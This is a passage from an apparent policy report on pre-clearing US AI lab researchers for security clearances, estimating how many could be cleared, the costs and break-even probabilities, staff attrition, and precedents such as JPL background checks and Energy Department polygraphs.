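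No lab has published figures on its staff's citizenship and immigration status, but each could produce them quickly. Every American employer must have new hires state on a federal form whether they are citizens, permanent residents or holders of another work permit, so a lab would only have to update the answers for people who have since naturalized. A government considering pre-clearing should ask for these totals first.

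Until then, planners have to assume a number. Suppose a lab has 500 core researchers, 65 percent of them were born abroad, and three in five of those have not naturalized. About 40 percent of the researchers are then non-citizens, which excludes 200 people. If 10 percent of the other 300 decline or fail vetting, the lab loses another 30 and keeps 270, or 54 percent of the original group.

If 46 percent of the researchers could not be cleared, and each researcher's odds were independent, only about 5 percent of five-person teams (0.54⁵) would keep all their members. Real teams often form around a shared university or adviser, so the losses would cluster, leaving some teams whole and others with no one.

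But few functions need every member of a team. If any one of k people can perform a function, the chance that at least one of them can be cleared is 1 − 0.46ᵏ. The next table applies this to a project with 20 essential functions, again assuming that each person's odds are independent, and that no one is counted towards more than one function.

| People able to perform each function | Chance of keeping a given function | Chance of keeping all 20 |
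|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | Almost none |
| 2 | 79% | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 13% |
| 5 | 98% | 66% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 96% |

A lab that depends on two or three experts for each function would almost certainly lose at least one function, even though more than half its researchers could be cleared. Step 2 therefore includes people who could take over from those experts. Teaching a scarce skill to several more people who are likely to pass would protect the project better than clearing dozens with a common one.

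### What to do about the rest

Five remedies are available, and none would restore the whole staff to classified work.

| Remedy | Who benefits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Faster naturalization | Permanent residents close to qualifying | Foreign ties remain |
| Waivers | A few irreplaceable people | A senior official must approve each one |
| Divided work | Anyone who can stay on unclassified tasks | Cleared staff cannot share secret results |
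| Export-control plans | Foreign persons doing unclassified work | Give no access to classified information |
| Allied clearances | Citizens of close allies | Need a government agreement and a sponsor at home |

**Naturalization** is the only remedy that makes a person eligible for an ordinary clearance. Permanent residents can usually apply after five years, or three if they are married to a citizen. If 80 of the 200 non-citizens in the example have green cards, and half of those have held them long enough, 40 could apply now. If the same 10 percent later fail or decline, the clearable staff would grow from 270 to 306. The company could pay for lawyers and fees without any change in the law. A special provision also lets the government naturalize up to five people a year after only one year of residence if they have made extraordinary contributions to national security. Congress could raise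 the five-person limit.

New citizens would still have their foreign relatives and bank accounts, so many of their clearances would be among the slowest to process. Citizenship is also weak evidence of trustworthiness. Alfozan had a naturalization interview scheduled for 6 November 2026, and if he had passed it, he could soon have applied for an ordinary clearance.

**Waivers** suit the rare person whom nobody can replace. Clinton's order lets an agency head or a designated senior official make exceptions to the limits on non-citizens to further "substantial national security interests". A strict citizenship rule could have excluded Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment that produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942 but did not become an American citizen until 1944. But an official who signs a waiver will take the blame if it goes wrong. Limited access also has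 to be tied to a specific project, so a government can't grant waivers before the project exists.

**Dividing the work** would keep the most people employed. Uncleared staff could go on improving general methods, smaller models and commercial products, and cleared colleagues could apply the results to secret models. The cleared group could read everything the others wrote but could not tell them which ideas had worked. Uncleared researchers would lose the feedback that makes them productive, and might spend months on a method their cleared colleagues had already tried and abandoned.

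The division is much easier to make before a trigger than after one, because engineers have to separate the code, data and discussion channels. Dividing early also limits what a spy can steal in the meantime. Reuters reports that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on improving its security infrastructure, so a large lab can evidently spare people for such work.

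**Export-control plans** would protect foreign staff who work on the unclassified side. A technology control plan sets out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions, and includes screening, training, and physical and information security. Existing exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some controlled technology without a license. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the government's policy is to deny them licenses for arms-related technical data. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep Chinese staff away from tests meant to draw weapons information out of a model, but let them use models in general.

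**Allied clearances** could help British, Canadian or Australian researchers whose own governments have vetted them. The United States usually accepts such clearances for people sent by an allied government or company, as the British mission to Los Alamos was. But a British engineer employed by a San Francisco lab normally has no government or company at home to sponsor her. The contractor rules' provision for citizens of NATO countries covers only NATO's own information under a NATO contract. A new agreement with Britain would be worth negotiating if the project needed Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but it would not help researchers from China or India.

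Without waiting for the government, a lab could start preparing by dividing its code and counting the staff who can perform each function. It could then help eligible permanent residents naturalize. If a function depended entirely on people who could not be cleared, the government would have to train replacements, grant a waiver or leave that part of the work unclassified.

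## What it would cost and when it would pay

The government would pay about $6,200 to clear one lab researcher at the Top Secret level, or $12.5 million for 2,000. Whether pre-clearing is worthwhile usually depends far less on this small cost than on how likely a trigger is, how long the vetting stays useful and how many people it drives away.

### Fees, forms and security staff

DCSA (2025) planned a 10 percent rise for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, but kept the previous year's prices.

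| Service | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, for agencies outside the Pentagon | $455 | $5,890 |
| Investigation and adjudication, for the Pentagon | $735 | $6,240 |
| The same with priority handling | Not offered | $6,739 |
| Continuous vetting for the Pentagon, per year | $94.80 | $94.80 |
| Inquiries abroad, if required | $990 | $990 |

Many lab researchers would need the inquiries abroad, and those with foreign ties would also need a $74 screening. For $280, an agency can add a search of public online information, a source Harris and Harris fault investigators for neglecting. The automated early checks that let someone start work before a full investigation ends are free.

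The Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions, Standard Form 86 (SF 86)* (2023) estimates that the form takes 150 minutes to complete. Someone who has lived in three countries will need longer, and investigators will also interview her. If the form and interview take one working day, worth $2,000, the total comes to about $9,800 per person, including the Pentagon's fee, the three extras and two years of continuous vetting.

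A cleared company must also employ a security officer, whether it sponsors one clearance or a thousand, as Jones points out in *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*. A lab that already does classified testing has this staff. At other labs, two security employees for 500 people, at $200,000 a year each, would add $800 per person per year. Jones thinks the largest cost for most contractors is paying new hires who cannot yet do classified work. Pre-clearing avoids that cost because researchers stay in their ordinary jobs during the investigation.

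A small program could cost more per person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) buys investigations from DCSA and adds 90.2 percent for its own processing, according to the eCFR's *Approval for processing applicants for access authorization*. The NRC bases the fee for its Q clearance on a Top Secret investigation, so at current rates an applicant pays about $11,200. About $5,300 of that goes to the NRC, whereas the Pentagon pays DCSA only $350 more for adjudication. An agency that set up a special office for AI staff would probably have costs closer to the NRC's, so a round $10,000 per person is a fair planning figure.

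Even a very broad program would be affordable. The data company Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Clearing them all at the Pentagon's price would cost $130 million, about 7 percent of the $1.85 billion in payments that DCSA expected from its customers in fiscal 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Working Capital*. Many of the 20,900 are not citizens or work abroad, so the actual cost would be lower.

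### The cost to people already waiting

Vetting lab staff would take investigators away from other cases. The Performance Accountability Council calls the growth in DCSA's backlog "concerning" and expects it to slow investigations in coming quarters. Cases opened to follow up on alerts about current clearance holders rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

Suppose DCSA puts 2,000 lab employees ahead of the 121,000 cases already open, and completes 10,000 cases a week. Everyone else waits an extra fifth of a week, or 1.4 days. Across 121,000 people, that adds up to about 170,000 days, or 85 for each lab employee. If four in five of those people are already at work because they passed early checks, the delay keeps the rest from work for about 17 days per lab employee. At $500 a day, that costs $8,500 per lab employee, more than DCSA's fee.

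The estimate is rough because a Top Secret case takes more work than the average one, which would raise the cost, and because the four-in-five figure covers all kinds of vetted workers. DCSA could avoid most of the cost by hiring investigators before it took on the extra cases, or by opening those cases gradually. It sells priority handling to agencies, but according to its *FAQs* for company security officers, contractors can no longer request urgent treatment for particular employees. A lab would therefore need an agency's help to buy priority handling.

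Other parts of the system have more spare capacity. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency completed about 723,000 adjudications in fiscal 2025, so 2,000 more would add 0.3 percent. GAO found that DCSA's industrial security staff of just over 470 carried out more than 4,600 security reviews of contractors that year, so five more companies would hardly change their workload.

### How the benefit wears off

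A clearance is useful to a future project only if its holder still does work the project needs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, found that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its hires for two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* lists 78 percent for Google DeepMind, 67 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Meta. These figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, in all kinds of jobs, so they may not describe researchers in 2026.

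Zeki's newer data can be used to check SignalFire's figures. If a company hires h people for each one who leaves, and grows by a fraction g in a year, its departures that year equal g / (h − 1) of its starting headcount. OpenAI's technical staff has grown by about 97 percent a year since 2022, and in 2025 it hired 5.7 people for each one who left, which implies annual departures of 21 percent. Anthropic's 152 percent growth and 22 hires per departure imply 7 percent. SignalFire's two-year figures work out to about 18 percent a year for OpenAI and 11 percent for Anthropic, so the two sources broadly agree. DeepMind looks less stable than it did, because it now hires only about two people for each one it loses, down from twelve in 2023.

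Growth is an even bigger problem for a one-time vetting drive. If OpenAI had vetted its whole technical staff on 1 January and then grown at Zeki's average rate, only 40 percent of that staff would be vetted a year later. To keep everyone vetted, the government would have to clear 118 newcomers for every 100 people on staff at the start of the year. A short list of essential people would probably grow more slowly than headcount.

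A program that covered all the leading labs would lose far fewer people than one that covered a single company, because many people who leave one lab go to another. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, Nolan reports. At OpenAI's retention rate, a single-company program would keep 67 percent of its people for two years. An industry-wide program would keep about 87 percent if 60 percent of the people who left OpenAI also joined other leading labs and their new employers could take over their clearances. But the most senior people often leave for startups with no classified work. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, did so in August 2026 with three well-known colleagues.

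People who stay may still change roles. Nolan cites a report that within a year DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its AlphaFold paper on protein structure, some to its Gemini models. The clearances of people who stay could also lapse, since current rules tie eligibility to a continuing need for access.

Automation could make a list obsolete even if nobody changed jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If that work succeeds, the engineers who write training code today may be easy to replace by 2028, and the people who direct and check the AI systems may be essential. The government would then have cleared some of the wrong people, although a project that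 needed fewer people would be cheaper to prepare for.

### The break-even chance

Pre-clearing someone pays, on average, if the chance of a trigger is higher than

p = c / (r × d × v).

The terms are:

- **p**, the chance that a trigger comes while the vetting is still valid. Only triggers that make her work secret count.
- **c**, the cost of vetting one person.
- **r**, the chance that she passes and still holds a relevant role when the trigger comes.
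- **d**, the number of days of delay that early vetting removes for her.
- **v**, the value of one day of her access to the classified work.

For example, c might be $10,000, r 0.6, d 120 and v $2,000. An r of 0.6 could come from a 75 percent chance that she stays and an 80 percent chance that, if she does, she is still in an essential role. A finished investigation would save about 120 days. The expected saving if a trigger comes is 0.6 × 120 × $2,000 = $144,000, so the break-even chance of a trigger is 10,000 / 144,000, or about 7 percent. If the vetting stays valid for two years, that is roughly 3.5 percent a year.

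This is a fairly low bar, but it applies to the chance of sudden secrecy, which may be much lower than the chance of a takeover. In the earlier illustration, a 20 percent chance of a takeover became a 5 percent chance of sudden secrecy, which would not justify the cost. If displacing other people in DCSA's queue adds $8,500 to the cost, the break-even probability rises to about 13 percent.

The value of a day, v, is the hardest term to estimate. Because d counts calendar days, $2,000 a day amounts to $730,000 a year, close to the $700,000 that *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports for some top software engineers around 2023. But pay is a poor guide to v. If a researcher can do unclassified work worth half as much while she waits, v is only $1,000 and break-even doubles to 14 percent. If she is the only person who can rescue a failing training run, and her absence also idles nine colleagues,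 v might be $20,000 and break-even 0.7 percent. By this formula, clearing thirty essential people at a lab can therefore be worthwhile even when clearing everyone else there is not.

### What departures and interim clearances do to the result

Suppose vetting drives away 1 percent of the staff and each departure costs $2 million, about a year's pay at the top of the market. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* repeats a claim that Meta was offering AI researchers more than $2 million a year in 2025. The expected loss is 0.01 × $2 million = $20,000 per person vetted. This raises the cost per person from $10,000 to $30,000 and the break-even point from 7 percent to about 21 percent.

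Halving DCSA's fee would lower the break-even probability of nationalization or classification by only about 2 percentage points, and three extra departures among 2,000 people would cancel that reduction. If more than 6.7 percent of staff left, vetting would cost more than it saved even if nationalization or classification were certain.

The $2 million figure may overstate the loss to the country. When a researcher moves from one American lab to another, her old employer loses much more than the United States does. Some who leave would have refused vetting after a trigger too, so early vetting only brings their departure forward. If everyone who leaves would have refused then, break-even would fall from 21 to 18 percent.

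Interim clearances weaken the case for pre-clearing staff more than any plausible change in fees would. The council's recent average for early checks on people in high-risk posts is 24 days. If a researcher could start work after that long, pre-clearing would save her 24 days instead of 120. The following table keeps the other values the same.

| Situation | Days removed (d) | Break-even, nobody leaves | Break-even, 1% leave |
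|---|---|---|---|
| Wait equals the contractor average, no interim clearance | 243 | 3% | 10% |
| Wait of 120 days, no interim clearance | 120 | 7% | 21% |
| 80% of staff get interim clearances after 24 days | 43 | 19% | 58% |
| A person certain to get one after 24 days | 24 | 35% | Never pays |

Even 24 days may be an overestimate, since Jones reports that interim decisions for contractors took about 7 days on average in 2022. At that speed, pre-clearing a person with a simple background would never be worthwhile, even if nobody left. DCSA made about 91,200 such decisions for contractors in fiscal 2025, so another 2,000 would add about eight days' work.

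The case is stronger for people who will probably be refused an interim clearance but eventually pass. They are less certain to pass, which lowers r, but even if only 60 percent passed, r would fall to 0.36 and break-even would be about 12 percent, far below the 35 percent for a colleague with a simple record. The longer waits in the table still apply to secret material for which officials do not accept interim clearances. If staff could be cleared before the project's buildings open, d is zero.

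### Who should pay

Individuals cannot pay for their own investigations, according to Government Executive's *Dropping the Price Point for Doing Background Investigations May Help Improve Vetting* (2022). If the government paid for pre-clearing, as it now does for contractors' clearances, officials could choose whom to clear based on their importance to a future project, but taxpayers would be subsidizing firms that can easily afford the fee. DCSA generally cannot start work until the sponsoring agency has set aside the money, so an agency told to pre-clear lab staff without extra funds would have to cut back on its own clearances.

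The NRC's fee is a precedent for charging companies. At its Q rate, 2,000 clearances would cost the labs $22 million. A company that paid would have some reason to limit its requests, and because it also loses when staff leave, it would avoid pressing people to be vetted if they might quit. But it would tend to choose staff who could help it win contracts, and a startup might be unable to afford the security office. A company's owners would also have little reason to pay for preparations that make it easier for the government to take over their company.

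Charging employees would be the worst choice. Current rules do not allow it, and the fee would give reluctant researchers one more reason to refuse. Only those who wanted a clearance for their careers would pay, and they may not be the people a project needs.

A sensible division would have the government pay to vet everyone on its list of essential people, and pay for enough extra investigators that other cases do not wait longer. Companies would pay for their security staff and for the hours employees spend on forms and interviews. If the rules allowed a company to add someone to the list, the company would pay the full cost of that case, including the agency's overhead.

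## Whether staff would refuse or leave

If vetting drove away even 1 percent of lab staff, the chance of a trigger would have to be about three times as high for pre-clearing to be worthwhile. The closest precedents suggest that few people quit over background checks alone. Many more protest when an employer makes intrusive checks compulsory, and their protests can delay or shrink a scheme for years. How many AI researchers would leave probably depends most on what happens to those who refuse.

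### Four kinds of loss

Some staff would refuse vetting. Others would accept a check but resign because they do not want to work for the military or under state control. Some potential recruits would never apply. Other staff would agree to a check, fail it and be moved to lesser work.

| Loss | Would a voluntary scheme avoid it? | What could undo that |
|---|---|---|
| Staff refuse vetting | Yes, if they keep their jobs and prospects | Good projects start to require a clearance |
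| Staff resign over military or state control | Only in part, since they object to the company's choices | A new military contract |
| Recruits never apply | Mostly, if the company says vetting is optional | Recruits expect it to become compulsory |
| Staff fail and are moved aside | No | Managers see the results |

A formally voluntary scheme can still put pressure on staff. One example is the Energy Department's rules on polygraph tests, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and examiners treat stronger reactions as signs of deception. Anyone could refuse the test, and the department could not note an employee's refusal in her personnel file. If her current job did not require the test, refusing did not affect her employment. But if she held or wanted one of the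 listed sensitive posts, the department could, and in some cases had to, deny her the post or the access that came with it.

An AI lab could end up in the same position without punishing anyone. Suppose a researcher declines vetting in 2027, and a year later the team that runs classified evaluations has the most interesting models. She cannot join it, and colleagues who can are promoted ahead of her. The company could promise that no existing job, pay rise or unclassified post will depend on vetting, and it could avoid telling managers who declined. It could not promise this for classified posts, so the scheme would become less voluntary as classified work grew.

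Staff who volunteer for early vetting risk being denied a clearance, which they would have to disclose on Standard Form 86 in later applications. A researcher with close relatives abroad might sensibly decline for that reason, although early vetting would save the most time for people like her if they passed.

### The OpenAI departures and the staff letter

In March 2026 at least two senior people left OpenAI soon after it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings, Mint reports. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware, gave the contract as her reason. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left for Anthropic. In the passages Mint quotes from his post, he praised Anthropic's talent and values and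 said he wanted to work again with people he trusted and return to hands-on research, but he did not mention the Pentagon.

Kalinowski's resignation, which she blamed on a military contract, is weak evidence of how staff would respond to vetting. She objected to what the military might do with the technology, and an optional background check would not have changed her mind. More people seem to have left for better pay. Dario Amodei said that "several dozen" OpenAI employees had gone to Meta during its 2025 recruiting drive, though as the head of a rival company he had an interest in saying so. Other staff objected without leaving. Thirty-seven employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and OpenAI worked with the Pentagon on additions to its own contract after the criticism.

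The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* has far more signatories but offers less evidence on this question. According to CBS News, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, worried about racing, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. A signatory might welcome strict government security or refuse to have anything to do with it, and the letter doesn't indicate which. It does suggest that many lab staff accept some role for the government in their work.

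### Background checks at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which builds space probes for NASA, is a closer comparison because its staff faced new background checks for unclassified work. A 2004 presidential directive required new badges at federal facilities, and NASA made contract employees answer a questionnaire and let investigators ask others about them. *Probing backgrounds* (Guinnessy, 2007) reports that all 5,000 JPL employees had to begin the process by 5 October 2007 or lose their jobs three weeks later. NASA's administrator told them that "we will miss those folks" who do not comply. Physics Today's *Courts rule in favor of JPL scientists* (2009) put "volunteer" in quotation marks when describing the choice.

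Twenty-eight JPL employees, about 0.6 percent of the staff, sued to block the security checks. According to Courthouse News, none had access to classified material, NASA rated them all low-risk, and most had worked at the laboratory for more than 20 years. More than 3,000 of their colleagues had already completed the process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JPL scientists sue to block security checks for staff*. One plaintiff, a technical editor with 29 years at JPL, said she would resign rather than comply. None of the others at the news conference had decided what to do.

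The 0.6 percent includes only people willing to sue their employer's main customer, so it is probably well below the share who objected. The plaintiffs said that resentment was widespread and that most staff felt too intimidated to speak. The figure also does not show how many would have quit, because in January 2008 an appeals court issued an injunction that let staff keep their jobs while refusing the checks. According to SpaceNews, the injunction covered all of JPL's more than 4,000 contract workers. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *NASA v. Nelson* in January 2011. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson*, the Court held that the checks did not violate any constitutional right to informational privacy that the employees might have.

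At JPL, a small group with free lawyers delayed compulsory checks for three years and then lost. A similar group at an AI company might have more effect on staffing. JPL's questionnaire was five pages long, while Standard Form 86 is more than a hundred. Engineers who wanted to work on planetary probes also had few other employers, whereas AI researchers who dislike their employer's vetting policy can often find similar work nearby. But a voluntary scheme would not threaten to dismiss people who refused, as JPL did.

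### Polygraphs at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The Energy Department began polygraph screening in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one of 59 charges. The department first tested about 800 people in high-risk programs and soon planned to test thousands more.

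Scientists at the laboratories objected to polygraph tests, though most accepted vetting in general. A commentary posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000) argued that nobody was protesting against background investigations or clearances. But half the members of X Division, the nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos, had signed a petition against polygraphs. Another petition, from an employee group at Lawrence Livermore, drew 466 electronic signatures, according to Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000). An expert panel convened by a House committee found "very negative" attitudes toward the tests among laboratory staff and explained that scientists are most comfortable with precise, reliable techniques.

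Energy Department staff had reason to doubt the polygraph. At the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' hearing *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003), Senator Jeff Bingaman gave an example from the National Academy of Sciences' review. If 10,000 employees including 10 spies took the test, 2 spies would pass and about 1,600 innocent people would fail. Only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. In *Polygraphs and Security*, senior scientists at Sandia National Laboratories warned that a false result could harm someone's career even after investigators exonerated them, which would make good staff harder to recruit and keep.

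The protests worked, but slowly. In October 1999 the energy secretary, under pressure from scientists and Congress, cut the number of people to be tested from more than 5,000 to about 1,000 (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Lab Polygraph Quotas Are Cut Sharply*, 1999). Congress then widened the program. Its 2000 law barred the secretary from considering a laboratory's "scientific vitality" when granting waivers (AIP, *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories*, 2000). After the Academy's review, the department dropped routine screening in 2006 and tested people only for specific causes, which cut the number subject to tests from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 (Cumming, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2007).

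It is much harder to say how many scientists left because of polygraphs. Hafner (2000) reported in *Commercial News* that annual departures from the leading laboratories, traditionally around 4 percent, had reached double digits in some fields. In one Los Alamos computing group, 14 of 34 full-time staff had left within a year or were preparing to. But this was the height of the dot-com boom, when a scientist on $90,000 could raise her salary by half and get stock options. NASA's Ames center in Silicon Valley, which had no spy case, was also losing engineers. The people Hafner interviewed mentioned money, tighter research funding and the treatment of Lee, but not polygraphs.

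John Browne, the laboratory's director, gave a calmer account in Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000). He said that overall attrition at Los Alamos had not changed appreciably in five years, and that budget cuts and private-sector jobs explained the losses in computer science as much as security did. He had an interest in reassuring people, but his claim about attrition is compatible with Hafner's figure, because a laboratory with thousands of employees can lose nearly half of one small group without much change in its overall rate.

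The effect on recruitment should worry AI companies more. A Los Alamos spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor (*At labs, tighter security poses security threat*) that the number and quality of applicants had held up, but more people were turning down jobs. The number of Asians and Asian Americans accepting the best positions had "virtually dried up". He gave no figures, and the prosecution of Lee was probably a bigger cause than the polygraph. Still, people who expected officials to suspect them stayed away, including American citizens who could have been cleared. Frontier AI labs recruit heavily from the same communities, so even a scheme open only to citizens could discourage people it would have accepted.

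Baker and Hamilton visited Los Alamos in the summer of 2000, after two hard drives of nuclear data had gone missing and been found behind a photocopier. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) reported that morale had been "devastated" by the Lee affair, a forest fire and the FBI's investigation of the hard drives. It concluded that the laboratories had already become less able to attract and keep top talent, and recommended consulting staff on the security rules they would have to follow. An AI lab could consult its staff in the same way with little effort. It could also leave the polygraph out of any early vetting, since an ordinary Top Secret clearance does not require one, though a secret project might add the test later.

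### The case that early vetting would keep people

Supporters of pre-clearing can reply that some staff want stronger security. One Los Alamos employee complained to Baker and Hamilton that background investigations had deteriorated and that a Q badge "is not worth what it used to be". The employee wanted people with the lower L clearance out of the building so that everyone inside could speak freely. Good vetting can make work easier by letting colleagues trust one another. Unlike most AI researchers, though, people at Los Alamos had chosen a career in secret work.

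Early vetting also lets staff decide whether to stay before there is a crisis. A researcher who learns in 2027 that she is unlikely to pass can move to unclassified work, train a successor or settle a debt. If a president took over the labs at short notice, she might have only days to choose between an intrusive investigation and a job elsewhere, and more staff might leave.

How many more would leave depends on how the takeover happened. When a new management team replaced the old one at Los Alamos in 2006, many people feared an exodus. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) relays a report that about 95 percent of employees had responded to job offers from the new managers. Those responses were not necessarily acceptances, and the employees already had clearances and would be doing the same work. The episode suggests only that a change of employer need not cause a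 mass departure if staff have time and a job offer.

A state takeover of an AI company would give staff other reasons to leave. Their shares might lose value, their pay might fall, and they might dislike working for the military. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center predicted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup. In the same article, Nevo replied that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Early vetting would not remove any of these reasons. It could keep only the people who would otherwise leave because of a rushed investigation, and they may be a small share of those who leave.

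### Comparing losses now with losses later

Departures caused by the scheme happen whether or not a trigger ever comes, while the departures it prevents depend on one. On average the scheme keeps more people than it loses if

a < p × (b − e).

Here a is the share of staff who leave because of early vetting, and p is the chance of a trigger. The share who would leave after a trigger is b if nobody had been vetted, and e if the scheme had already run. Suppose p is 5 percent, b is 20 percent and e is 15 percent. Then a must be below 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.25 percent, or 5 people out of 2,000. The table below gives this limit for other values.

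| Chance of a trigger | Limit if vetting prevents 5 points of later losses | Limit if it prevents 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 people | 10 people |
| 20% | 20 people | 40 people |
| 50% | 50 people | 100 people |

The formula counts every departure equally, which biases it against early vetting. People who leave now may well join another American lab, but losses after a takeover come when the project most needs its staff. If each later loss mattered three times as much, every limit in the table would triple. At a 5 percent chance of a trigger, the scheme could then lose at most 15 of 2,000 staff, or 0.75 percent, and still break even if it prevented 5 percentage points of later losses.

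A compulsory scheme could easily exceed that limit. A voluntary one might not, because people who dislike vetting could decline and stay. But the volunteers would tend to be comfortable with government work, and most would probably have stayed after a takeover anyway. Clearing them early would save time but prevent few departures. Relying on volunteers might also leave a future project short of the people most inclined to question it, if they are the ones who decline. Keeping staff is therefore a poor reason to start vetting now, but this is not an argument against a small scheme that people can refuse without penalty.

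### What a pilot should measure

A pilot could not measure the effect on departures precisely. Suppose 10 percent of staff leave in an ordinary year. To have a good chance of detecting one extra departure per hundred people, a trial would need about 14,400 people in each of two groups, by the usual sample-size rule of 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01². The two groups together would outnumber the researchers and advanced engineers Zeki counted at ten AI companies. A trial that invited 100 people and compared them with 100 others would reliably detect only an increase of about 12 percentage points or more.

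The pilot should therefore count events that are more frequent than resignations or happen sooner. The simplest measure is how many people decline an invitation, and why. A company could also run an anonymous survey before the pilot begins, asking staff whether they would accept a background check, a clearance, a polygraph or a government employer. The survey should ask about each separately, because the weapons scientists accepted clearances but fought polygraphs. Someone outside the company should collect the answers, since staff may not tell their employer that they are thinking of leaving.

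The company should compare how many recruits accept job offers before and after it announces the scheme. It could ask candidates who decline whether vetting influenced them, and check whether acceptances fall among Chinese American candidates or others who might expect suspicion. People who never apply are harder to count, but interviews at the universities where the labs recruit would give some idea of how many the scheme deters.

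For at least a year, the pilot should also track people who decline or fail vetting, comparing their pay, promotions and projects with those of similar colleagues who passed. If they fall behind, the scheme is no longer voluntary in practice. The pilot should report all these results by team as far as privacy allows. When Pete Beckman, a computer scientist who worked on software for simulating nuclear tests, left Los Alamos in 2000, four colleagues went with him to the same company. Five resignations would barely change the figures for a large lab, but they could leave nobody to perform an essential function.

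## Whether vetting now would commit the government or alarm its rivals

If lab staff were already cleared, a president might be readier to take over the labs, and Chinese leaders who noticed the clearances might conclude that a takeover was coming. Both effects would probably be small if the government cleared a few dozen people for secret work that already exists. They would grow as it cleared more people who have no secret work now but might be needed for a future project.

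### How preparation could turn into commitment

If the staff already had clearances, a takeover would leave the labs idle for less time, which could give a president more reason to order one. But if preparing a secure site would take longer than clearing the staff, vetting them early would not shorten the delay or add to that reason. Missing clearances also haven't stopped determined officials in the past, as Groves showed with Oppenheimer, and a president set on taking over the labs could be just as impatient.

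Officials might also mistake a cleared workforce for readiness. A president who hears that two thousand people hold clearances may not ask whether they have secure rooms and computers, or whether there is a legal basis for keeping their work secret.

Even a slight push toward a takeover could matter, because a mistaken takeover would cost far more than vetting can save. In the earlier example, vetting one person costs $10,000 and saves $144,000 if a trigger comes. At a 10 percent chance of a trigger, clearing 2,000 people gives an expected surplus of

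2,000 × (0.10 × $144,000 − $10,000) = $8.8 million.

Suppose that a takeover which would not otherwise have happened does $10 billion of harm. If clearing the staff raises the chance of that takeover by 0.088 percentage points, the expected harm cancels the surplus. Nobody could measure an effect that small. Someone who expects a takeover to do good would count the increased chance as a benefit, so this argument should persuade only people who think a takeover would be a mistake or come too early.

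Offices and contractors that do the vetting would have an interest in continuing it. Harris and Harris want private firms to carry out much of the checking, and those firms would presumably earn a fee for each case. Such schemes can grow, as the Energy Department's polygraph program did when it spread from about 800 people to more than 20,000. But the fees would give the contractors no reason to prefer nationalization, because they would earn the same amount if the labs stayed private and did classified work for the Pentagon. At $10,000 each, 2,000 cases would also bring in only $20 million, a tiny fraction of Amazon's planned spending on government computing. Companies that build classified data centers have much more to gain from secret AI than companies that check backgrounds do.

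Changes inside the labs might be the hardest to undo. A lab that expects to need cleared staff has a reason to put citizens in charge of its essential functions and to train deputies for its foreign experts. Some of this makes the company more resilient. But a foreign researcher who loses her place on the main model is unlikely to get it back, even if the government later cancels the vetting scheme. The company would also be easier for the government to take over, and if foreign staff left and those who volunteered for vetting rose to senior posts, fewer employees might object.

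Clearances also give officials power over companies and critics, even without a takeover. If researchers need clearances to do their jobs, an official can stop one of them from working by suspending her clearance, or stop a project by suspending the whole team's. President Trump used this power against a company in April 2025.

### The order against SentinelOne

Trump fired Chris Krebs, the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in November 2020 for refusing to endorse the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election. Krebs later became chief intelligence and public policy officer at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered action against the clearances of Krebs and his colleagues there. Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) and the digital rights group EFF both describe this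 as canceling the clearances of the company's executives and employees.

In the White House memorandum *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump told agencies to revoke Krebs's own clearance, but only to suspend those of his colleagues, "pending a review of whether such clearances are consistent with the national interest". The suspension applied to people at all "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", which could include other employers. Trump did not accuse any of these colleagues by name, and he set no deadline for the review.

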